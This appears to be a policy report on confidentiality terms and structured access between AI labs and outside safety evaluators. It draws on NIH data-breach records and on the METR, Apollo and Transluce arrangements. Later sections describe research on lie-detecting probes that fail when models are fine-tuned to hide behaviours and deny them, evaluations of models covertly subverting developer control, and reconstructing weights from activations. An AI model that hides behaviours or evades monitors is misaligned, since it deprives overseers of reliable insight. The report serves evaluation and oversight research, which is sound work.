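The lab would have to use some other law against him. In the United States the obvious candidate is trade-secret law, which can apply to someone who uses or discloses a secret when he knows, or has reason to know, that it came to him through a breach of confidence. The lab must show that it took reasonable steps to keep the information secret, which is a good reason to have a written agreement even with a trusted researcher.

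The lab's legal position gets worse with each transfer. Suppose the friend posts the transcripts on a forum and 500 strangers download them. He probably had reason to know that they were confidential, but many of the strangers did not, and once the information is public there may be no secret left to protect. Copyright can help the lab get copies removed from websites, and Meta used it, rather than its research licence, to get copies of LLaMA removed from GitHub, but it is far from settled whether copyright protects a model's weights or its answers.

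A court order wouldn't recall every copy either. A judge can order the researcher and her friend to delete their files, and punish them if they refuse. But the judge can't do much about unidentified downloaders, and may have no power over downloaders abroad.

Public law backs up the contracts that govern health data. A federal statute restricts approved NIH users' disclosure of identifiable information about research participants. Under the privacy rule, a hospital that knows of a pattern of serious violations by a recipient must take reasonable steps to end it. If those fail, the hospital must stop sharing and report the problem to the US health secretary. An AI lab usually has only its contract, so it has to discover any breach, prove it and pay for the lawsuit itself.

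### What NIH's records show

By July 2018 NIH had approved 42,292 requests for genetic data and identified 38 violations, or about 0.1 per cent, according to its *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations*. NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* (2018) lists the violations case by case. About a dozen came at least partly from NIH's own mistakes, such as a software bug that recorded a rejection as an approval. In seven, researchers went beyond their approved project. Five concerned embargoes on publication.

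Only three cases clearly involved an approved user exposing controlled data to unapproved people. One researcher uploaded data to a file-sharing site, where three unapproved people downloaded it. Another posted information about participants on a public website. A third gave data to a journal that had asked for it for peer review. The three entries contain no sign that anyone was selling data or trying to harm NIH.

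The usual punishment was a suspension. NIH imposed 14 of fixed length, ranging from one month to six.

The record since then is similar. NIH confirmed 40 more violations between July 2018 and May 2024, according to *Human Genomic Data* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Ten were merely failures to cite the database in a publication. Seven involved research outside the approved request, seven were security breaches such as compromised servers, and in three, unapproved users accessed data. NIH's committees imposed penalties in eight of the 40 and were still investigating nine as of September 2024.

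The share of researchers who break the rules is probably higher than the one in a thousand that NIH discovered. NIH found the later violations through researchers' annual reports, their own admissions and whistleblowers. It didn't proactively audit whether researchers encrypted the data or locked up their servers, and GAO warned that it might be missing unreported violations. If NIH discovers one violation in ten, the true rate is about 1 per cent. NIH is most likely to miss deliberate onward sharing, because the people who do it have good reason to hide it.

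McIntire (2026), in *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for ‘Race Science’*, an investigation for the *New York Times*, counted at least 63 occasions since 2007 when NIH data was improperly released, misused or left vulnerable to theft. He also reported that in 2024 a researcher in China obtained data on American children by faking an affiliation with a US university, and an agreement is of little use when the person signing it lies about who they are.

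### Promises to delete

NIH often asks researchers to destroy data, and its records show that many confirmed they did. When one study mistakenly included 77 people who had not consented to broad sharing, NIH obtained confirmation from all 64 users who had downloaded the file. But McIntire reports that NIH relies heavily on good faith, and his main case shows how this can fail.

In 2018 Bryan Pesta, then a management professor at Cleveland State University, asked NIH for data from a study of about 9,500 children in Philadelphia. His stated topic was differences between men and women in brain size and cognitive ability. Emails that emerged in a later lawsuit show that a graduate student working with him had called this "a sneaky way" to get data for comparing intelligence between races. NIH approved the request. Pesta and the student analysed the data on a computer in Pesta's home, and in 2019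 they and two others published a paper on ancestry and intelligence.

NIH ordered Pesta to stop work and began an investigation. About a year later, with the investigation still open, NIH approved his request for a second dataset, from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study of more than 11,000 children. In 2021 it suspended him from its repositories for three years, the most severe penalty it had ever issued. The university fired him the following year.

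Pesta denies misleading NIH, but the ABCD Study's organisers maintain in *Good open science improves the lives of America’s youth* that he did, and that he shared the data with an unauthorised person. He told university investigators that he had destroyed the data as instructed, but he could not say whether the student had made a copy from his computer. The student and his colleagues have continued to cite the ABCD data in their publications. They were already ineligible for access, so they lost nothing when Pesta was suspended.

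Facebook had a similar experience on a much larger scale. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, ran a personality quiz that about 270,000 people installed as a Facebook app. At the time, Facebook also let apps collect data about users' friends, and it later estimated that up to 87 million people might have been affected. Kogan had permission to collect the data but not to pass it on, and he gave it to a company linked to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. When Facebook found out in 2015, it removed the app and demanded proof of deletion. Kogan and Cambridge Analytica both certified that they had destroyed the data, and Facebook relied on these certificates about computers it did not control. In March 2018 Facebook announced it had received reports that some of the data still existed, and it suspended both Kogan and Cambridge Analytica. Cambridge Analytica insisted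 it had deleted everything.

An agreement can give the data's owner a right to inspect. From 2012, UK Biobank, a charity that holds health data on British volunteers, let researchers download data and required them to delete it when their projects ended. In April 2026 an anonymous tip led it to three offers of its data on a Chinese online marketplace. In two cases, people who were not registered on the project had exported the data through a registered researcher's account, according to UK Biobank (2026). The charity banned the investigators and institutions involved, and believes that nobody bought the data. Its oversight committee then recommended that it confirm that old downloads had been deleted and audit the results, as its agreements already permit.

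Labs should ask for the same right, but an auditor who searches a laptop and finds nothing can't rule out copies elsewhere.

### When breaking the agreement pays

Suppose somebody offers a researcher $200,000 for her transcripts. If she sells them, there is a 10 per cent chance that the lab will catch her, in which case she must pay $500,000. Her expected penalty is 0.1 × $500,000, or $50,000. If she cares only about money, the agreement doesn't deter her, because the offer is four times as large. It would deter her from accepting $30,000. (All of these figures are invented.)

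If the seller had to hand over the proceeds when she lost in court, the price at which selling becomes worthwhile would rise only to about $55,600, because she would still keep the proceeds nine times out of ten.

Ten per cent might well be too high. The lab has to notice the leak, trace it to her and prove its case. If it has a 50 per cent chance of noticing the leak, a 40 per cent chance of tracing it once noticed and a 50 per cent chance of winning once it is traced, the chance of all three is 10 per cent.

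The lab could write a larger penalty into the contract. At $2 million, the expected penalty would equal the offer. But if the researcher has only $100,000 to her name, she can't pay $2 million, or even $500,000, and her real expected penalty is $10,000. (Courts may also refuse to enforce a sum far above any plausible loss.)

Logging increases the chance of detection because the lab can compare a leaked transcript with its records of which account received which answers. If this raises the chance of catching the researcher to 50 per cent, and she can pay the penalty, the expected penalty becomes $250,000, which is more than the offer. One NIH programme, All of Us, already works somewhat like this. According to GAO, researchers must analyse its data on a cloud platform that sends an alert when somebody moves a large amount of it, and the programme conducts random audits. But a lab can use logs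 only to show that a researcher was one of, say, five people who received a transcript, not that she forwarded it from her own laptop.

Making the institution liable solves the problem of the researcher who can't pay, and gives the institution a reason to supervise her. Suppose that $20,000 of training and monitoring would reduce the chance of a leak during a study from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, and that a leak the lab catches would cost the institution $2.5 million in damages and future work. If the lab catches half of all leaks, the precautions save the institution 0.04 × 0.5 × $2.5 million on average, or $50,000, which is well above their cost. If it catches only a tenth, they save $10,000 and the institution might not bother. Liability is therefore a much stronger incentive when the lab also keeps good logs, which help it catch leaks.

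NIH's agreement lists no fines, and the main penalty for a violator is losing access. That threat is serious for a genetics department that needs NIH data every year, but much weaker for someone who already has the file they wanted.

### Accidents

This calculation does not apply to a researcher who leaks something by mistake, because she never weighed the gain against the penalty. Harsh penalties might make her more careful, but they also give her a reason not to report the leak.

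In one of NIH's early cases, a researcher realised that their work had gone beyond the approved project and reported it. NIH suspended the researcher for three months, the same penalty it gave three others for the same kind of violation. If NIH would otherwise have had a one-in-ten chance of finding out, staying silent would have led to an average suspension of about nine days instead of three months. NIH seems to have become more lenient since. GAO found that it often imposed no penalty on researchers who identified their own violation and quickly corrected it.

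Labs would be wise to copy the later policy. Hurel and colleagues suggest safe-harbour terms, which protect good-faith researchers from legal claims, and a lab could extend them to anyone who promptly reports a mistake.

A lab also has to make mistakes less likely. The Next Web reported that UK Biobank sent GitHub 80 legal notices between July and December 2025, asking it to remove data that researchers had inadvertently posted. A scientist who uploads a data file along with her code probably doesn't know she is breaking an agreement, so a larger fine would hardly have helped. Software that scans for keys and transcripts before researchers publish their code would help more, as would keys that expire automatically.

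### What agreements do better than technology

Contracts are the main protection for know-how, because no software can stop an evaluator from describing a training method in conversation. An agreement can forbid this and specify which facts are confidential, which may not be obvious to someone who works with several labs. Hurel and colleagues' list goes further and includes "IP non-compete clauses". A narrow clause that barred evaluators from using what they had learned to build a competing model seems reasonable. A ban on working for competitors would exclude most experienced evaluators, since their value comes partly from having tested models from several labs.

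An agreement also establishes in advance who is responsible. Under NIH's contract, a named scientist and a named institution must report any problem, explain it and propose a fix. NIH can suspend them without first winning a lawsuit. After one violation, an institution reminded all its approved users of the terms and had a senior official start reviewing every project description. Many of NIH's violations involved people who had drifted beyond their approved project, and for them a clear statement of the limits, followed by a reminder, probably works better than a threat.

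Finally, most recipients want to receive data again. The journal that obtained controlled data for peer review was not an approved user, yet it and its reviewers destroyed their copies when NIH asked. An established evaluation group has a similar reason to comply, because it would lose the access its work depends on if it became known for leaking. A temporary contractor, or a researcher about to leave the field, depends less on future access, so a lab would be unwise to give them the same access just because they signed the same agreement.

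## What do labs and outside evaluators agree to now?

Established evaluation groups have a lot to lose if they leak. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting a few of them work inside the companies, where they see internal material that earlier evaluators seldom saw. In return, they accept limits on what they can publish. The labs and evaluators have publicly described the main terms, but apparently nobody has released a full contract.

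OpenAI and Anthropic both made promises about outside evaluators' access in September 2026, after details emerged of how OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Anthropic has come closer than OpenAI to providing that level of access.

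### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. It compared the team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The six METR employees have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish.

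Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training. So it shows the material to evaluators, who publish their conclusions and as much of the evidence as they can.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first major report under these terms, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but it said Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard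 to describe without revealing what they covered.

METR's older agreements with Anthropic gave the lab more formal power than the new terms do. Anthropic could veto publication of a review that came out on 20 October but was arranged before the new terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic made no redactions. The difference from the November review probably has more to do with access than with Anthropic's attitude. The October reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, whereas the November team had seen a great deal of other non-public data.

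METR used another arrangement in its pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earlier in the year. It wrote a private report for each company, the company approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote one public report. METR says the companies had no editorial control over the public report. But because each non-public fact needed approval, a company could withhold one by doing nothing. Under a right to redact, the company would have to request the cut, and METR could tell readers about the request.

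### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. Under its protocols, OpenAI can redact confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication. The four arrangements otherwise have little in common. The table draws on the evaluators' announcements and on OpenAI's statements, as reproduced in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

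| Evaluator | What it is studying | Access | Further limits on reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Remarks by employees need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Saved versions of the model, records of its behaviour and monitoring records from that run | None announced |
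| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; a handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | How to monitor and debug training | Model internals | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

Goodfire's work appears to involve white-box access to a closed model. As of January, Charnock and colleagues had found no outside evaluator trying this. Goodfire's work is also the least like an independent audit. Mowshowitz thought it looked a lot like contract work, and cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but Goodfire had turned it down.

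Transluce has published the fullest terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce's staff can request more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

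The ban on reporting about internal-only models is a serious restriction. If Transluce found that an internal model deceived its users twice as often as the public one, it could not publish that result, even with the technical details removed. It could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the complete, unredacted findings. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to this committee. That is better than leaving them to the managers whose work Transluce is assessing, but the committee is still part of OpenAI's governance.

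Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI has a better rule on redactions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It calls its right to describe the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of the pilot (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).

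The rule on conversations is much tighter. Apollo cannot publish information from a discussion with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal. OpenAI also keeps a list of employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR.

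Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots", and that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to them. None of the groups has access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work, so evaluators have to know what to ask for. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

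### Apollo's complaint

By early December Apollo was complaining publicly about its access. Alex Meinke, its head of research, said that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo had already said that the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. OpenAI called Meinke's claim a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026).

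OpenAI's November announcement leaves room for this dispute. It names four claims for Apollo to assess:

- Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control.
- Strong tests do not provoke models into subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Anyone monitoring a model's reasoning would be able to detect it.

Access to part of one model's training could provide evidence about the first claim, but only for that part of that model, and it would reveal very little about internal use. OpenAI had promised only "selected" models and "relevant" training data for the first of two stages. Those words leave open who does the selecting, and OpenAI could interpret them narrowly without obviously breaking its promise.

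The agreement seems to have left OpenAI in control of the scope, which is the kind of gap that flow governance should close. Apollo can say publicly that the access is too narrow, as it has done, or walk away, but nothing in the published terms lets it compel OpenAI to provide more. If the two sides had listed the models, training stages and types of record before the work began, readers could at least check which side was right.

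### What happens to the material afterwards

The published terms deal much more with what evaluators may report than with what they may keep. Transluce's announcement contains no deletion rule, no deadline for reporting a leak and no penalty for passing material on. It also doesn't cover whether Transluce's staff may discuss what they saw with METR or Apollo, which are studying the same company. The contracts probably cover some of this, since clauses on deletion and disclosure are standard in other fields, but outsiders can't check.

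The working arrangements provide some protection anyway. OpenAI supplies Transluce's staff with devices and infrastructure on its own premises, and Anthropic supplies equipment to METR's team. If the transcripts never leave the lab's machines, the lab can close the accounts and take back the laptops when the project ends, so it doesn't have to rely on a certificate of deletion for a computer it has never inspected. These arrangements don't cover what the evaluators remember, or any records they keep to defend their conclusions.

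OpenAI's protocols also include conflict disclosures and "cool off periods". A cooling-off period normally makes someone wait before taking a job that would create a conflict of interest. If an evaluator has learned how a lab trains its models, waiting before joining a competitor would make that knowledge less valuable, since training methods change quickly.

### How METR keeps other people's secrets

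The labs also depend on rules that the evaluators write for themselves. In February 2026 METR described a policy with six confidentiality levels, from public information to information that only one project team may see. These levels govern who inside METR may know something, and METR uses four separate classes to decide how securely to store data. The policy covers information about METR's funding and its relationships with labs, as well as about the models.

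METR puts the level at the start of each document and Slack channel name, so nobody has to remember it. Staff can't share a document outside the organisation unless somebody has explicitly marked it for sharing. For each evaluation, METR also makes a secret copy of its testing and analysis code, because changes to the code might reveal which model it was testing or what it had found. Only the people evaluating the model can open this copy or the transcripts.

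Much of METR's policy concerns conversation. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR warns them about meeting titles on screens outside conference rooms, thin walls, and betting on public prediction markets with inside knowledge. It keeps a log of slips and near misses, and staff review each one.

METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so these internal barriers matter more than they did when it mostly tested finished models. They can keep one lab's secrets from the other only if METR staffs the two projects with different people, or if those who work on both are very disciplined. METR has passed a SOC 2 Type I audit, a basic independent check of its security controls, which gives outsiders some reason for confidence. But this type of audit examines the design of controls at one point in time, not how well they work over months, and METR has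 disclosed two security incidents this year.

Some of METR's rules also limit what the public can learn. Staff may point out that a lab's safety policy lacks a component METR recommends, because the policy is public. But METR asks them not to say, outside official statements, that no lab has a model close to being able to do some task. Such a remark might answer a legislator's question, but a listener who knows which labs METR works with could treat it as a report on all their unreleased models.

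### One clause, two uses

The main dispute about these agreements is over clauses that prevent copying but can also let a lab hide bad news. Suppose an evaluator tries 200 attacks on a lab's monitoring system, and the system misses 40 of them (both figures are invented). The evaluator could publish the failure rate, the method behind the successful attacks, and the details of the model's training that made the method work. The method would help attackers, and the training details would help competitors. The failure rate would not help either group very much, but it would embarrass the lab. A contract that lets the lab remove "non-public information" would let it remove all three, because it has not published any of them.

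The labs have security reasons for wanting such clauses. Anthropic told METR that its redactions in November were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a commercial motive, but it is also a safety argument for anyone who believes that a faster race makes AI more dangerous. METR was studying how AI speeds up AI research, so much of the best evidence would presumably also help other developers speed up theirs. This is a bad case of the bundling problem, because redacting that information also removes the evidence METR needs to support its findings.

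There is little sign so far that Anthropic used its rights to hide a conclusion. METR published its finding that AI was substantially speeding up the company's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models in use in July were low, but it also included the less favorable judgment that the models had plausibly already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

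METR had also checked Anthropic's redactions before. When Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by its models in 2025, METR saw the non-public evidence and judged the redactions justified on balance (METR, 2025). It assessed the redactions in a similar report the following March against four criteria (METR, 2026). An evaluator who has read the full text can tell readers whether the redactions look reasonable, but readers then have to trust its judgement about the redactions as well as the risk.

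Ajeya Cotra, a researcher writing in a personal capacity, doubts that this is enough. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that the science of loss of control is too young for auditing in the usual sense. Accountants can sign off a company's books because they agree on what the books should contain, but researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Other scientists therefore need to see the evidence and argue about it.

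METR's November assessment supports her. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about what to make of it. This ambiguity made the redactions matter more, because outside specialists might have noticed something that both groups had missed.

Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of the British Parliament, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November. White (2026), who replied as the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee either the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Parliament might have been able to read the report in confidence, but every additional reader increases the risk of a leak.

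The best current terms at least partly separate the two uses of the clause. Apollo's agreement rules out redactions made only because a finding is unfavourable, and METR, Apollo and Transluce can all disclose that redactions affected their conclusions. A stronger version would list the kinds of information a lab may remove, such as training methods and working attacks, and let evaluators publish everything else, including failure rates. Someone outside both organisations would also need to settle disputes about what belongs on the list.

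### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

Confidentiality rules also affect what a lab's employees will tell an evaluator. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

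The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was how it was done. In a letter, the three said they feared the way OpenAI had communicated the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI maintains that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

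Both accounts could be partly true. An employee might have permission to talk to an evaluator and still pass on something outside the agreed scope. Outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI acted fairly without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. But unless the company has told them privately, its remaining employees don't know exactly what the rules allow either. Some will probably share less with evaluators than they're permitted to, to be safe. OpenAI could reduce this caution by publishing what its staff may discuss with an approved evaluator.

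### Safe harbours and the EU's code

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) proposed that labs promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for testing models in good faith, provided they disclose flaws responsibly. Account suspensions matter because a researcher who tests a model's safeguards behaves much like someone trying to misuse it.

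That proposal was mainly about researchers using public models through ordinary accounts. An embedded evaluator has permission to run the tests, but the lab may treat part of the published report as a breach of contract. A safe harbour for evaluators would therefore need to protect specific kinds of publication. It should not protect someone who gives transcripts to a competitor and claims to be doing research.

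The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary code that sets out one way for labs to comply with the EU's AI Act. Labs that sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the lab can't find a suitable evaluator. After release, they must give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to the version with the fewest safeguards, and to the chains of thought of both where these are available.

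Signatories may not retaliate against those evaluators, legally or technically, for their testing or for publishing what they find. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as threats. They must also follow the lab's disclosure procedure, but the lab can't use it to delay publication for more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing a finding would increase the danger. The code also requires a lab to get the evaluators' permission before training on their test questions.

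The 30-day limit is a useful model for private agreements. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had included time to fix problems before publication among its principles for assessors in September. A lab needs that time if a report describes a working attack, but without a deadline, the delay can last until the finding no longer matters. The code's post-release access rules wouldn't help Transluce publish its results about internal-only models, though, because those rules apply to models on the market.

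### When governments decide who gets access

The US government has influenced labs both to expand and to restrict access. Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz says OpenAI presented its November agreements as a way to keep that pledge. He finds this plausible but thinks the agreements fall well short of Altman's separate promise of employee-like access.

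The government has also taken access away. In June it barred Anthropic from distributing two models to foreign nationals. A contract between a lab and an evaluator can't override such an order, so an evaluation group with staff from several countries could lose part of its team mid-study, even if everyone had kept their confidentiality promises.

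## Can researchers be given only the access their study needs?

Confidentiality clauses restrict what evaluators do with material they have already seen. A lab can also limit what it shows them, but not if it hands over the weights, which allow every possible use of the model. A researcher who wanted the weights to measure one internal signal can also run the model without its filters, train away its refusals or give the file to a friend. This is the bundling problem at its worst, because the lab can't provide the one use a study needs without providing all the others.

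When the lab hosts the model instead, it can allow each kind of use separately. One researcher might get only the model's answers, another might also get token probabilities, and a third might fine-tune the model without seeing its activations. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) describes the aim as minimal sufficient access, the least access that still lets a researcher do her work.

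### What each kind of access is for

Bucknall and Trager sort access into sampling, fine-tuning, inspecting a model's internals, modifying them, and background information. A lab could divide some of these further:

| Function | What the researcher can do | Research that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Send prompts and collect answers automatically | Tests of dangerous abilities and of safeguards |
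| Token probabilities | See how likely the model rated each possible next token | Precise measurement, robustness research |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on her own examples | Searches for hidden abilities, work on new alignment methods |
| Activations | Read the numbers inside the model as it answers | Interpretability, detectors for deception |
| Gradients | Calculate which small changes would most affect the result | Strong attacks, robustness research |
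| Changing activations | Suppress or replace part of the computation | Tests of whether an internal feature causes a behaviour |
| Background information | Learn about the training data and architecture, or compare the model with smaller relatives | Explanations of why a model behaves as it does |

Access to token probabilities is a small extra permission that can reduce the number of queries a study needs. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of answering "yes" to a question, a researcher who can only sample must ask about 3,000 times to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing that answer. With token probabilities, she can read the probability directly after asking once.

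The same function can also give researchers more or less access. Charnock and colleagues classify fine-tuning as grey-box access, but as white-box access if the researcher also defines the training objective.

To find out what access researchers need, Bucknall and Trager collected safety papers that five AI organisations had published since 2020, along with papers that cited them. They recorded which models each of the resulting 66 papers studied and what access it used. They also interviewed 12 researchers.

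Needs varied a lot by field. Five of the 15 papers on evaluation worked entirely through an API, while none of the 19 on alignment or the 25 on interpretability did. Almost three-quarters of the alignment papers involved fine-tuning. Interpretability papers made the most use of activations and other internals.

These counts probably understate what outsiders need. Seven of the interviewees, all based at universities, said they chose projects largely according to the access they could get, so counting papers misses the projects they never started for lack of access. The study is also three years old, and interpretability methods then worked mostly on small models.

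Some of the researchers' requests would be very easy for a lab to meet. They wanted to know exactly which model they were using, and to keep using it after a newer one came out. One author had based an explanation on the assumption that a model was trained with human feedback, and learned only after publication that it wasn't.

### Testing for a sign of deception

Suppose a researcher wants to find out whether some signal inside a lab's closed model shows when the model is lying. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, ran this kind of study at the UK's AI Security Institute, using models whose weights anyone can download. Their four lie detectors needed quite different access:

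- A second AI model read the first one's reasoning and answer, and judged whether it had lied. This takes only text.
- A classifier put 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions to the model after each answer, and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". This takes token probabilities.
- Two probes used activations from a single layer of the model. One averaged its score over the whole answer. The other asked the model whether it had just lied and used the activations at its reply.

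A simple probe multiplies each number in the layer by a separate weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Researchers find the weights by training the probe on answers they already know to be honest or false.

To test a probe on the closed model, the researcher must set the model's standing instructions so that it lies in some conversations and not in others. She also needs a few thousand conversations, the activations from one layer, and some computing time to train the probe and test it on conversations not used in training. She doesn't need gradients, fine-tuning or the lab's training data for this version of the study. Releasing the weights to her would allow her to compute gradients and fine-tune the model anyway, and would give her a permanent copy of the model with all its other capabilities.

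She may not even need to see the activations. Bucknall and Trager point out that a researcher can train a probe on numbers she can't read. A hosted experiment might go like this:

1. She writes her code and tries it out on a mock model, a stand-in that works in the same way but contains nothing secret.
2. The lab reviews the code and runs it on the real model.
3. The lab's server stores the activations, trains the probe on half of the conversations and tests it on the rest.
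4. The server deletes the activations and sends her a short table of results.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) discusses the proposal for a mock model, which lets an auditor find most of the bugs in her code before she works with the real model.

This arrangement greatly reduces the amount of data that leaves the lab. For example, a study might record activations from 5,000 conversations with 200-token answers, at a layer that produces 8,000 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, the activations would take up 16 gigabytes, while the results would fit in an email.

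The researcher has to choose those results carefully, though. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification by AI agents and reported an AUROC of 0.979. This score is roughly the chance that the probe ranks a random deceptive example above a random honest one, so 0.979 looks close to perfect. But with the threshold set to raise false alarms on 2 per cent of neutral turns, the probe caught only 56.8 per cent of the deceptive runs. With false alarms limited to 1 per cent, it caught 18.9 per cent. A researcher who had agreed to receive only the AUROC would have been far too optimistic about the probe. She should ask for detection rates at several thresholds and the number of examples used to calculate each rate.

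*AgentDecept* also shows that a study can sometimes do without access to a closed model's internals. It tested transcripts from Google's Gemini by replaying them through an openly available model and reading that model's activations. This is a good way to check whether a transcript contains deception, but it can't show whether Gemini itself has an internal signal for lying.

### When the list of needs is wrong

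The access listed above would not have been enough to produce the most important finding in Cooney and colleagues' study. Their probes detected lies well when the researchers instructed a model to lie. Median balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared) was 0.85 for one probe and 0.81 for the other. When the researchers fine-tuned 13 models to have hidden behaviours and deny them, the scores fell to 0.52 and 0.65, where random guessing would score 0.5. A researcher without permission to fine-tune would have concluded that her probe worked, even though it might fail on the models she was most worried about.

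"One layer" was also too narrow. Cooney and colleagues searched across layers and types of classifier to find the best combination, and nobody could have told them beforehand which layer to request. For all the layers of an 80-layer model, the 16 gigabytes would become 1.28 terabytes. The size matters less if the data stays on the lab's server, but the study still needs permission to use every layer.

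They also checked an earlier probe study that reported catching at least 96 per cent of lies with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. They found a discrepancy in the released code that set the threshold, and after they corrected it the detection rate fell to 73.2 per cent. A table of summary statistics would not have revealed the mistake. Hosted experiments therefore need published code, and preferably a second researcher with permission to rerun it.

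Exploratory research is even harder to fit into a list. A researcher studying how a model works often notices something odd, looks at another layer, changes an activation to see what happens, and ends up with a new question. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees said that for interpretability "you'd need everything". Another thought researchers could map some of a model's structure without seeing the actual numbers, while a third expected even this to reveal the size and number of the model's parts.

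A sensible compromise is to let researchers explore freely on an open or older model, then give them narrow access to the frontier model once they know what they want to test. But this won't work for studying abilities that only the largest models have, which seven of the 12 interviewees brought up.

Narrow permissions can also reveal more in combination than they do separately. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) notes that a user may be able to extract information about one component of a model through access to another. Casper and colleagues give the example that sharing a small subset of the weights is probably harmless, but sharing the products of weights and activations may let somebody reconstruct the weights. For instance, if a product is 6 and the activation is 3, the weight must be 2.

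The same thing can happen on a larger scale. Part of a layer typically multiplies its inputs by a grid of weights and adds up the results. If a researcher can read both sets of activations, the inputs and the sums, each example gives her an equation for every sum. With 8,000 inputs, 8,000 sufficiently different examples are enough to solve for all the weights in that grid, apart from rounding errors, even if she was only given permission to read activations.

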